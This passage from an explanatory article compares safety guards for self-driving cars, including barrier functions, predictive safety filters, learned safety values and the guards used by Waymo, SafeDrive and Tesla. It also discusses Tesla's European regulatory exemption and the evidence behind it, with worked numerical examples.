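The ellipse excludes some positions that are still inside the lane. A car pointing straight ahead could move 85 centimetres to either side before touching a line, but $h$ reaches zero at 60 centimetres. If the car points 5 degrees towards the nearer line, the limit is about 45 centimetres, because the front corner is closer to the line.

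In simulation at 8 m/s, steering that swung 5 degrees each way repeatedly took the unguarded car over the lane lines. With the filter, the car stayed in its lane. Its sideways acceleration was about 2 m/s² or less, apart from a first correction at about 4 m/s².

In the real-car test, a driver on an open area of a closed track tried to steer out of a virtual lane at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. A precise satellite positioning system and motion sensors supplied measurements 200 times a second, and the filter ran equally often, with its decay rate set to 1. Near the edge of the lane, the filter overrode the steering just enough to turn the car back, then returned full control to the driver once the car was safe. Sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s², well under the UN limit for lane keeping.

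The car slightly left the ellipse in places, although the theory implies it never should. Vörös and colleagues attribute this to modelling errors. Their model ignores sideways slip in the tyres, and they also noticed a delay between turning the wheels and the car changing direction. The unused strip of lane left enough room for the error, and the car never crossed a line.

This is good evidence that the method can work smoothly on a full-size car. A person was steering, but that matters little because the filter treats a command the same way whoever issues it. The low speed matters more. The fastest run was only 36 km/h, and the researchers say that higher speeds will require a model that includes the tyres and the flexibility of the steering. They also leave it to other software to determine whether the driver means to change lanes, without which the filter would block every deliberate lane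 change.

### Finding a margin that the brakes can maintain

A barrier function is valid only if, in every state it counts as safe, at least one available command satisfies its condition. The 1.8-second rule fails this test at motorway speeds. At 30 m/s it counts a gap of 54 metres as safe, because $h$ is zero there. But a car braking at 8 m/s² needs just over 56 metres to stop from that speed, so it will hit a stationary obstacle unless it can steer away.

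The simplest version of the optimisation has this gap because it assumes that commands have no limits. One repair is to include the braking distance in the margin:

$$h = \text{gap} - 1.8v - \frac{(v - v_a)^2}{2b}$$

where $v_a$ is the speed of the car ahead and $b$ is how hard the guarded car can brake. While it is closing on a car that keeps its speed, braking at $b$ now always satisfies the condition. The price is an earlier intervention. In the car-following case, with $b$ set to 6 m/s², the extra term takes 8.3 metres off the margin and leaves only 0.7. With a decay rate of 1, the guard has to brake at 2.7 m/s² immediately, instead of 0.56. If the car ahead might brake too, the formula needs further terms.

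Using distance alone causes another problem. If $h$ is the gap minus five metres, its rate of change is the difference between the two speeds. The pedal command doesn't appear in that rate, because the pedal changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards, so the optimisation has nothing to adjust. Engineers can include speed in $h$, as the 1.8-second rule does, or use an extended version of the method that also limits how the rate of change itself may change.

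An engineer can find these problems on paper when there is only one pedal and one car ahead. A full description of a vehicle includes its position, direction, speed, sideways slip and rate of rotation, and every neighbouring car adds more quantities. Nobody can write down a valid $h$ for all these quantities by inspection. Choosing a simple shape inside the safe region, as Vörös and colleagues did, makes the problem manageable but leaves out part of that region. They cite earlier lane-keeping research that used optimisation programs to search for a suitable formula. Other researchers learn the function from data, as in the Princeton design. The remaining option is for the guard to search for an escape from the car's current state, without a formula for the whole safe region.

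### Planning an escape in every round

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. They designed it for controllers that learn by trial and error, whose commands can be almost anything, and it works with any such controller without changes. In every round, the filter looks for a complete plan of $N$ commands:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2$$

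Every state the plan predicts must be safe, every command must be within what the vehicle can do, and the last state must belong to a small set, like the invariably safe states in the Munich design, from which a simple controller is known to keep the car safe.

Only the first command has to be close to the network's. The others serve to show that a way out exists, and they may look nothing like what the network would do next. The filter works as follows:

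1. It searches for a plan that meets the conditions and whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one.
2. If it finds a plan, it executes the first command and stores the rest.
3. If it finds none, it executes the next command from the last plan it stored.
4. If the stored plan runs out, the car has reached the final safe set, and the simple controller takes over.

The car therefore always has a valid plan, provided it had one at the start and the model predicts its movements correctly. To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger learn it from data and account for how its uncertainty varies with the state and the command.

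The fail-safe planner from Munich also stores an emergency manoeuvre, but it accepts or rejects the proposed path as a whole. A predictive filter can choose a command between the two. In the car-following case, under the same assumptions as for the backup controller, the predictive filter also passes the network's acceleration until 1.2 seconds. Then, instead of braking at 6 m/s², it computes the mildest command that still leaves an escape, which is braking at about 2.9 m/s². If the car ahead keeps its speed, the braking stays near 3 m/s² and then gradually eases.

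This is gentler than the backup but later than the barrier function, which began to correct the command at once. The car also has no spare distance. If the driver ahead brakes, the filter must immediately brake at the full 6 m/s², and a small error in the measured gap could cause a crash. Designers can add a margin to the conditions, but this gives up some of the freedom that the filter was meant to preserve.

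Racing is a demanding test because a fast lap uses the whole range of a vehicle's behaviour, and a cautious guard would slow the car down. In 2021, Zeilinger's group at ETH Zurich put a predictive filter on a miniature remote-controlled racing car. They computed a safe set in advance from a model of the car, and the filter extended it during the drive by finding routes back into it. They applied the filter to a human driver and to a neural network that had learned by imitation, and it kept the car within the track during aggressive driving. However, a track is simpler than a road because its edges don't move and their positions are known in advance.

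A cruder version shows why the conditions on the plan matter. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) adds a filter to a learned controller that steers an electric vehicle along a path. The filter tries several steering rates in a short simulation and picks the acceptable one closest to the controller's choice. In 30 ordinary tests, the filter barely changed the typical distance from the path, which was 0.387 metres without it and 0.386 with it. When the researchers started the vehicle up to 4.2 metres off the path, the filter intervened often, but the vehicle still sometimes left the permitted corridor. Recovery may have been impossible from some of those starts. Even so, a short simulation does not establish what happens after it ends, and the researchers do not present their filter as a formal guarantee.

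A car could also weave from one side of its lane to the other without breaking a safety condition. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that make the vehicle settle towards an intended path, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance example. The designer can require the car either to stay within a certain distance of the path or to converge to it completely. Each added requirement is another reason for the guard to change the network's command.

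### When no command satisfies the conditions

Sometimes the optimisation has no solution. Suppose another driver, travelling at 10 m/s, cuts in 25 metres ahead of the self-driving car. Under the 1.8-second rule, $h$ drops at once from a comfortable value to −11 metres. With a decay rate of 1, the guard would have to brake at 11.7 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver on a dry road.

The self-driving car can still stop in time. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres, and it has 31 metres even if the other car brakes just as hard. But a program that finds no solution returns no command, and the vehicle needs one within a fraction of a second.

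The usual remedy is to let the guard break a condition at a price. Engineers add a slack variable, $s$, which measures the size of the violation, and a large penalty for using it:

$$\min_{u,\,s \ge 0} \lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 + W s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + s \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

With a large $W$, the guard uses slack only when it has to. The problem now always has a solution, as long as the slack applies only to the safety conditions and the vehicle's own limits do not contradict each other. In the example, the guard brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s². This is safe with respect to the car in front, but it is a large correction. If the other driver keeps to 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² would be enough to match the speeds with 8 metres to spare.

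Slack also removes the guarantee that $h$ stays positive, because the proof requires the guard to meet the condition in every round, and with slack it may not.

Predictive filters have a similar weakness. They can reuse the stored plan when a search fails, but that plan depends on the accuracy of the model that produced it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened conditions, which has a solution in every round. It finds the smallest violation of the original conditions needed over the whole plan. The size of that violation serves as a barrier function, which the guard reduces from round to round until the original problem has a solution again.

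This restores part of the safety guarantee lost by allowing slack, because the car provably moves back towards safety. The car could still hit something before it gets there. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method on numerical examples, which don't show how it would perform on a real vehicle.

### Braking and steering share the same grip

A tyre can push against the road only so hard, in whatever direction. If a car's tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and it is braking at 6 m/s², they have about 5.3 m/s² left for turning:

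$$\sqrt{8^2 - 6^2} \approx 5.3$$

At full braking, the tires have no grip left for steering, so the car keeps going straight regardless of the steering command. Two guards that limit braking and steering separately can therefore each approve a command when the car cannot carry out both together.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control*, include this limit for each wheel of a car with four-wheel steering. The greatest sideways force that a wheel may use is

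$$F_y \le \mu F_z \sqrt{1 - \rho - \left(\frac{F_x}{\mu F_z}\right)^2}$$

where $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_z$ the load on the wheel, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $\rho$ a reserve. If a wheel is using 60% of its grip for braking and the reserve is 0.15, it may use 70% for steering. Without the reserve it could use 80%. The friction value is an estimate, and an error in it shifts every one of these limits.

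The guard receives ten pairs of front and rear steering angles from a neural network and corrects them in order. After each correction, a model of the car predicts the next state, which determines the limits for the next pair. A barrier function with slack also limits how fast the car rotates and how far it slides sideways. Because a separate controller sets the speed, the guard can reduce the steering when braking has used up the grip, but it can't ease the brakes to free grip for steering. Easing the brakes might be the better choice when swerving round an obstacle.

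The researchers first trained the network to imitate an expert controller, on 181 simulated drives at 30 to 60 km/h. They then trained it further with the guard in place, so that when its own commands became riskier than the expert's it learned to propose something closer to the corrected ones. In emergency lane changes at 80 to 90 km/h, they compared four versions by how far the car strayed from the intended path:

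| Version | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.46 m | 0.12 m |
| Network with a fixed guard | over 3 m, manoeuvre failed | not reported |
| Network with the new guard, not trained together | 1.87 m | 0.50 m |
| Network and new guard trained together | 0.34 m | 0.10 m |

The middle rows cast doubt on the idea that engineers can add a smallest-correction guard to any network. In these manoeuvres, both guards made an untrained combination of guard and network follow its path much less accurately than the network did alone. A plausible reason is that making the smallest change in each round doesn't always produce the smallest change over a whole manoeuvre. If the guard reduces the steering at the start of a swerve, the car begins to turn too late and needs more steering afterwards, when the tyres have little grip left.

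Tracking error is not always dangerous, because a car that leaves its path may still be under control. But in an emergency lane change the car has to follow the path to get round the obstacle, and an error of three metres is almost a full lane width.

Training the two together solved that problem in simulation but did not produce a strict guarantee. On a slippery bend, the jointly trained system briefly exceeded its own handling limits, which the slack permits. In the emergency tests, it slid sideways at an angle of up to 8.6 degrees, compared with 8.0 for the network alone. Xiong and colleagues note that a larger angle does not by itself mean that a car is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies a predictive filter even to a car that drifts, sliding its rear tyres on purpose.

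Joint training also weakens one of the main reasons for having a separate guard, which is that it can stay the same when engineers replace the network. The formulas for grip and handling would still apply, but the good results came from a network that had learned to work with this particular guard. Each new network would need the same training and new tests with the guard.

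## The case for a guard that is itself learned

All the guards described so far need someone to define danger with a limit, a rule or a formula. A line or two is enough for one slower car on a motorway, but in a city the first sign of danger may be a cyclist glancing over her shoulder or a ball rolling out between parked cars. Supporters of a learned guard think that nobody can write enough rules for city traffic, and that the rules people do write are too crude. Examples of the results are the slow driving under TransFuser's guard and the Munich guard's needless interventions over right of way.

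The alternative is to train the guard from data too, but separately from the driving network. The driving network learns to reach the destination, and the guard learns only to judge whether a command or path is likely to end in a crash.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a guard of this kind in its driverless robotaxis. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* mentioned a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its driving model generates, but did not call the layer learned. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described it as an AI-based system that monitors every proposed path. The layer checks each path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", using techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative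 AI. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to act as a "hard backstop".

This is a short description of a component that Waymo calls non-negotiable. The two posts leave out

- what information the layer receives, and whether it interprets the sensor data itself;
- how often it rejects a harmless path or passes a harmful one;
- what the car does after a rejection.

They also don't explain how a learned system enforces a hard limit. Perhaps ordinary calculations enforce the physical limits, while learned parts handle questions such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

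The one clue about the layer's inputs is Waymo's statement that the part of the model that generates the car's paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, it is less independent than the word "separate" suggests.

Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, and said in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That record reflects the whole system, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is due to the guard without knowing how often the guard intervened and what would have happened if it hadn't.

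### Learning a safety margin

Researchers have published much more about how a network can learn to judge danger. A common method starts with a margin, $g$, that is easy to measure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and that turns negative when the car crashes. The present margin isn't enough, because the car may already be past saving. The guard needs the smallest margin that the car will have from now on, if it carries out a given command and then does its best to stay safe. This quantity is called $Q$:

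$$Q(x,u) = \min\{\,g(x),\; V(x')\,\} \qquad\qquad V(x) = \max_u Q(x,u)$$

Here $x$ is the current situation, $u$ is the command and $x'$ is the situation that follows. $V$ is the smallest margin the car will have if it drives as safely as possible from the start. If $V$ is zero or more, the car is in a recoverable state.

In the car-following case, an engineer can work out both values by hand, using the gap between the cars as the margin and the same assumptions as for the backup controller. If the self-driving car brakes at once, it ends up 17.9 metres behind the other car, so $V$ is 17.9. If it first accelerates at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, as the network proposes, it ends up 15.6 metres behind, so $Q$ is 15.6.

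Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a full driving scene, so engineers train a network to estimate $Q$. A program tries out commands in a driving simulator. After each one, it moves the network's estimate towards the smaller of the measured margin and the network's best estimate for the next situation. With repetition, the estimates become accurate first for the instant before a crash and then for earlier and earlier moments, until the network can recognise a car that is still on the road but already too fast for the next bend.

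### A learned filter for racing drivers

Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a guard this way for people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. This is the Princeton design mentioned in the previous section. The margin is the smaller of two distances, one to the edge of the track and the other to the nearest other car. The network receives 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip of its tyres, the distance to the track edge in 11 directions and the position of the nearest opponent. A second network learns the fallback by searching for the command with the highest $Q$ in each situation.

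Ordinary driving contains few near-crashes to learn from, so the researchers created them. In each round of training, the car got up to speed, sometimes while trying to overtake. The program then issued random or deliberately harmful commands until the car was in trouble, and the networks started to learn only after that. In 40% of cases, the program held the throttle fully open before learning began, to imitate drivers who miss their braking point. Training took more than three weeks on one computer, mainly because the simulator cannot run faster than real time.

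The guard lets a command through if

$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.7. This is a step-by-step version of the barrier condition in the previous section: in each round, the safety value may lose at most 30%. In the car-following case, $Q$ would have to be at least 12.5 metres, so the proposed acceleration passes. If the network kept accelerating, the check would first fail after 0.8 seconds, and the guard would hold the car at roughly its current speed, which is an earlier and gentler step than the backup controller's hard braking. (The simulator guard runs 30 times a second, which makes the same 0.7 a good deal more lenient.)

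When a command fails, the guard tests 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback's, and executes the acceptable one closest to the driver's. The researchers also tried searching all possible commands using the learned $Q$ alone, but found the resulting safety unsatisfactory. A plausible reason is that a wide search tends to find commands whose safety the network overestimates. Searching only the line reduces this risk, because the fallback's command at one end is one that the second network has learned to consider safe.

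For the user study, 83 people drove a BMW racing car around Silverstone, with one slower Mazda as an opponent. They drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in one of three groups, then five more minutes without help. In the ten-minute session, 29 people had the new guard, 25 had no guard, and 29 had a last-resort guard. The last-resort guard used the same learned value as the new one, but did nothing until that value reached zero, and then took over completely. Participants knew only that they might receive help.

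| | New guard | Last-resort guard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time intervening | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change | 0.184 | 0.305 |

(Steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1.)

Drivers with the new guard had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than drivers without a guard. They also felt more in control and found the drive smoother than drivers with the last-resort guard did. Their ratings of control and smoothness did not differ significantly from those of unaided drivers. The new guard intervened more often than the last-resort guard but more gently, which evidently bothered drivers less.

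The evidence on collisions is weaker. The group with the new guard had fewer than either of the other groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. In training, the opponents never tried to cause a crash, because a guard trained against opponents that did would have made overtaking impossible. The learned value therefore reflects how these simulated opponents usually drive, and does not assure safety against one who swerves on purpose.

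The test conditions also favored the guard. The researchers trained and tested it on the same circuit, in ideal weather, with exact measurements from the simulator. We therefore can't tell from the study how the guard would handle an unfamiliar road, where a driving network most needs one. The condition has been proven to keep the car safe when it uses the true $Q$, but not when it uses a network's estimate of it. Oh and colleagues did not try to verify the estimate, but they point to statistical and model-based methods that could.

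### Scoring 128 paths in Seoul

A racing guard needs only track edges and one or two other cars. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, apply learned checks to city traffic, using cameras and laser scanners. Their system, from Seoul National University, works in this order:

1. It starts with 256 typical paths taken from recorded driving, adjusts them to the scene and gives each a rough safety score.
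2. It keeps the best 128. For each, it predicts how the road users nearby would move if the car took that path.
3. It estimates the probability of avoiding each road user at each half-second of the next four seconds, and the probability of staying on the drivable part of the road.
4. It combines these with scores for progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving, and drives the path with the highest total.

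The score for avoiding collisions is a product:

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{h=1}^{H} p_i(h)$$

where $p_i(h)$ is the probability of staying clear of road user $i$ at time step $h$. With ten road users, eight steps and a probability of 99.9% in every case, $P$ is 92%. A single value of 50% would cut it to 46%, and an engineer could look up which road user was responsible and when.

SafeDrive is better described as a driving network with built-in checks than as a guard. It only ranks paths and does not block any command. If all 128 paths are bad, the car takes the least bad one, because there is no minimum score and no fallback. Adding a minimum would not be simple, because a threshold that suited a quiet street could reject every path on a busy one. With 40 road users instead of ten, the same 99.9% gives a $P$ of only 73%. The checks also use the same processed sensor data as the part that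 proposes the paths, and the researchers trained everything together.

Even so, it provides a rare direct comparison between a learned check and a hand-written one. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real driving, Kim and colleagues tried three ways of avoiding collisions within the same system:

| Method | No-collision score |
|---|---|
| One learned score for the whole scene | 99.2 |
| Simple rule: drop paths that overlap with others' predicted movements | 99.3 |
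| Learned check of each road user separately | 99.5 |

The learned check reduced the shortfall from 0.7 to 0.5 points. That would be a worthwhile reduction in crashes, but the scores are rounded and come from one benchmark, in which surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. The simple rule also did slightly better than the cruder of the two learned methods. These results support a modest version of the claim that rules are too crude.

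The complete system caused 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes. It took 67 milliseconds per decision, or about 15 decisions a second, compared with 50 milliseconds for an established planner using the same sensor processing. In the Bench2Drive simulation, where other traffic does react, it succeeded on 42.4% of routes. That was the best result in the researchers' comparison, but TransFuser v6 succeeded on 99.0% without a guard.

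According to The Next Web's *A Korean AI model scores every possible driving path for safety*, the team is working with Korean companies to test SafeDrive in real vehicles. The article also praises the "auditable decision trail" that the scores provide. The scores show which danger the network rated most likely, but not why it missed another. In one failure, the car passed a stopped vehicle whose door was starting to open, and hit the person getting out. A driving instructor's rule to leave a door's width beside stopped cars might have prevented this, and an investigator could have seen at once whether the car had followed it.

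*SafeVL* (2025) tries to pick up such cues with a model that interprets images and language and classifies a driving video as safe or unsafe. The paper argues that checks based mainly on the movements of objects neglect visual information. But Waymo reports that models of this type are too slow for real-time control and are poor at spatial reasoning, so they seem better suited to advising the driving network than to checking each command.

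### A second network to check the first

The main objection to a learned guard is that it brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because the network doing the checking is also hard to inspect. The one for the racing simulator is tiny by current standards, but it still has at least 100,000 adjustable values, too many for anyone to review one by one. Retraining it to fix one mistake can change its output in any other situation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their safety scores are predictions and not formal guarantees.

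Supporters reply that judging a path may be easier than producing one, because a guard can be trained solely to judge whether a path is safe. It doesn't have to choose a route, keep passengers comfortable or make progress. SafeDrive provides some evidence for this. Its path generator scored 89.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM without any safety scoring, and the complete system scored 91.6, although part of that gain came from better predictions of how others would move. In the racing study, however, the learned judgement was not good enough by itself, and the guard became reliable only with the help of a second network that had learned to drive to safety. Judging a path in traffic also requires predicting what other people will do, which is much of what makes driving hard.

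Another reply is that two imperfect networks can be safe together, provided they make different mistakes. This is the doer/checker argument again, which depends on the two networks failing independently. If half the harmful paths involve an obstacle that neither network recognises, the guard can at best halve the risk by catching all the others.

Training a guard on different data from the driver should help it make different errors. A network that imitates good drivers is trained on few near-crashes, while the racing guard learned almost entirely from them. SafeVL's developers created unsafe versions of safe drives for the same reason. This doesn't establish that the guard's errors differ from the driver's. The racing guard checked people, whose mistakes are unlike a network's, and SafeDrive's checks share their view of the scene with the part they check. Waymo warns against a driver "grading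 its own homework", but it has published no figures on how often its driving model and its validation layer fail together. The tool it uses to review its cars' driving afterwards is built from the same underlying model as the driver.

The best-supported reply is that engineers can put hard limits behind a learned guard. If a short program like openpilot's makes the final check on each command, its limits hold whatever the driving network and the guard do, and engineers can test it as thoroughly as they could without the learned guard. Researchers have also developed ways to check a learned fallback while the car is driving, for example by computing everywhere it could take the car before relying on it.

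How much it helps to put fixed limits behind a learned guard depends on the limits. In the car-following case, a learned guard that failed to detect the slower car would allow the acceleration of 1 m/s², and so would a fixed cap of 2 m/s² behind it. A rule about stopping distance would catch the mistake within a fraction of a second, but only if the gap measurement came from a source other than the network that missed the car, such as a direct radar reading.

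## The case for training safety into the network instead of adding a guard

Some engineers would rather put the effort into training the driving network than add a guard. They argue that good driving depends on too many small judgements for anyone to write down as rules, and that a guard's limits will sometimes forbid the safe action. Tesla is the best-known company that takes this view. Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, shares part of it.

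### Judgements that are hard to write as rules

Tesla used to write much more of its driving software by hand, in separate modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that this made the software easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his examples. A car that comes to a puddle can drive through it or briefly enter the empty oncoming lane, and when there are animals on the road, the car has to judge whether they will cross or stay where they are. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. He argues that a network trained on human driving also learns human values.

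The car-following case can illustrate his point. The command to accelerate at 1 m/s², which looks like a mistake, could be the start of overtaking, since drivers often speed up as they pull out. Moving 3.5 metres sideways with a gentle 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration takes about three seconds. The gap lasts 3.8 seconds, so the car would reach the next lane in time. The barrier function would still have made it brake at once. A backup controller that could only brake in its lane would have taken over after 1.2 seconds, with the car about a metre into its lane change.

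A fixed limit can rule out the only way to avoid a crash. Suppose a crate falls onto the road 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car has to move 1.5 metres sideways to miss it. Braking at 8 m/s² would take 14 metres, so the car can't stop in time. If a guard limits lateral acceleration to 3 m/s², the swerve takes one second, or 15 metres of road, and the car hits the crate. At 6 m/s² the swerve takes 0.7 seconds, and the car finishes it about a metre before reaching the crate.

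These examples count against particular guards more than against guards in general. The Munich fail-safe planner, for example, can swerve as well as brake. The network may also be accelerating because it has failed to detect the slower car, rather than because it plans to overtake. In that case, a car without a guard will keep accelerating until the network detects the slower car or a person brakes.

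Engineers who rely on training have to remove that mistake from the network itself. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, described his team's approach in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. The team searches its recordings for unusual scenes and situations the system handles badly, then trains on more of them. It also trains a world model, a network that simulates what will happen next on the road, and uses it to recombine real recordings into new situations.

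Kendall says this produces careful behaviour that nobody programmed. At a turn with a blocked view, the car edges forward until it can see, and in London fog it slows down. A rule about stopping distances would also slow the car in fog, and an engineer could calculate by how much. To find out how much the trained network slows the car, engineers have to test it in every kind of fog they can think of.

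### Wayve's safety sub-system

Kendall is sceptical of people in the industry who ask for end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees". He says that combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gets "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. He also thinks it naive to expect that anyone could trace an intelligent machine's action to a single line of code, which is close to what supporters of traffic rules want from a guard's log.

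But in the same interview he says that developers can't just add more data and hope that hallucinations go away, and that the architecture has to be "safe by design". Wayve's published diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not find out what it does, but points to a 2024 blog post in which Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex" that could take in information from additional sensors.

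Wayve's wording doesn't make clear whether this sub-system can override the rest of the network, which would make it a guard, or only supplies information. If it only supplies information, it is another part of the driving network, and a mistake later in the system could still affect how the vehicle drives. Understanding AI suspects that both Wayve and Tesla play down the separate parts of their systems for marketing reasons. Guan and colleagues report that many research systems called end-to-end also retain structured components, including safety filters, and they list safety assurance while driving among the field's open problems.

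### Tesla's evidence for its European application

Tesla has had to defend its position in detail to get its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), approved in Europe. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on all kinds of road while a person supervises. It does not comply with UN Regulation 171, but Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets a manufacturer apply for an exemption for new technology if it can show that the technology is at least as safe. Tesla published its evidence in a document titled *Article 39*.

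Tesla writes that the network's path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization", which makes it incompatible with deterministic rules. Taken literally, this is a weak argument. Openpilot's network is not deterministic in that sense either, and the panda still blocks any message above its limits. A cap on the output works whatever produced the output. Tesla's other argument is better: many of the rules, it says, stop the system from taking safe actions that it has learned. The company asked for permission to

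- start manoeuvres by itself and leave out hands-on-wheel warnings on motorways, as long as a camera can monitor the driver;
- do the same on other roads;
- start manoeuvres even when the monitoring system has just warned the driver;
- exceed the limit on lateral acceleration;
- sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

In support, Tesla compares cars that the network drove under supervision with similar Teslas that people drove themselves. The table shows one measure, the number of automatic emergency braking activations per million miles in North America in the first ten months of 2025.

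| Type of road | Network driving, person supervising | Person driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30.9 | 118.6 | −74% |
| Main through road | 34.4 | 176.0 | −80% |
| Busy town street | 44.1 | 231.2 | −81% |
| Local access road | 55.9 | 343.8 | −84% |

Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the network driving, depending on the type of road.

These differences are large, but Tesla lists several factors that could explain part of them. Its fleet figures do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. People may also switch the system on when driving is easy and take over when it gets hard. Tesla therefore describes the results as observational associations, not estimates of cause and effect. A separate study on fixed routes in six European cities recorded the weather and time of day, and found no safety-critical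 events in more than 230,000 tests. But each test was a single encounter with something like a traffic light or a roundabout, so one drive could produce many tests.

The supervising person also affects the figures. If that person sees trouble coming and brakes, the emergency brake doesn't activate, and the network gets the credit. Tesla's European data give some idea of how much this could matter, because they come from company drivers whom Tesla trained to intervene as little as possible. On local access roads, the emergency brake activated 683 times per million miles with the network driving and 654 times with a person driving. The network's 84% advantage disappeared on these roads, but that result rests on only 37 activations, so the true rate could be well above or below the human one. On the other types of road in Europe, the network still did much better.

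### An emergency brake that stays on

Automatic emergency braking is a guard, and it evidently stays active while Tesla's network drives. Tesla logged 67,434 activations in about 1.9 billion miles of supervised network driving in North America, or one every 28,000 miles. UN Regulation 171 forbids a driving system from switching off the emergency brake. Tesla asked to be exempted from five rules, but not from this one.

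Tesla doesn't say how many of those activations prevented a crash and how many were false alarms. The emergency brake may also share weaknesses with the network. Tesla lists eight cameras as the system's means of observing the road, so the brake probably relies on the same images.

Tesla compared cars driven by a network under a person's supervision to cars driven by a person alone. The result suggests that adding the network helps. But both groups had an emergency brake, so the comparison can't show that a trained network makes a guard unnecessary.

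### Cornering at more than 3 m/s²

The evidence on lateral acceleration is more directly relevant to fixed limits. Tesla counts 55% to 75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² with the network driving, and concludes that the system "already rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold". That is true only in comparison with human drivers. Off the motorway in Europe, Tesla's test cars reached that threshold 304 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every three miles, while people driving themselves reached it more than once a mile.

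Ordinary bends are enough to cause this. On a roundabout with a radius of 15 metres, a car reaches 3 m/s² at only 24 km/h. Tesla's numbers are good evidence that a cap of 3 m/s² is too low for town driving and would cause many false interventions, but they are not evidence against having a cap at all. A cap of 5 or 6 m/s² would probably leave most ordinary turns alone and still stop a violent swerve at high speed.

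The UN limit is also meant to give the driver time to react. Tesla asked to exceed it while letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, and each change makes the other riskier.

### What the regulators approved

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of its own test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres that Tesla's cars had driven in Europe with the system. RDW compared those data with data from recent Teslas without the system, a fairer comparison than with older cars. In June, RDW rejected claims that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

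Two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), explained the reasoning on exemptions in a June presentation, *ADAS L2 developments*. They say an end-to-end system "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits", and that traditional tests are hard to repeat on it. This supports part of Tesla's argument.

However, RDW attributes the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver", not to the network alone. The Finnish authority Traficom (2026) likewise calls monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". Tesla also writes that safety does not depend on the network performing flawlessly, and that judging the system on its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise it. The driver is therefore this product's fallback, as with openpilot.

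How well that person works as a fallback is disputed. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor, told WardsAuto that it is difficult for drivers to re-engage after long periods of being less involved. Traficom adds that drivers must first get their hands onto a steering wheel that may be turning. The network can also react faster than a person, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver, and takes this as a sign of attentiveness, but that is still about 13 million lane changes. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal safety regulator in September whether Tesla's monitoring works, after someone had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel.

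RDW requires Tesla to report on the system every month instead of once a year. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones. At an average of 50 km/h, that distance takes 480,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a rate of one fatal accident per million hours, so human drivers would most likely have had no fatal accidents over that distance either.

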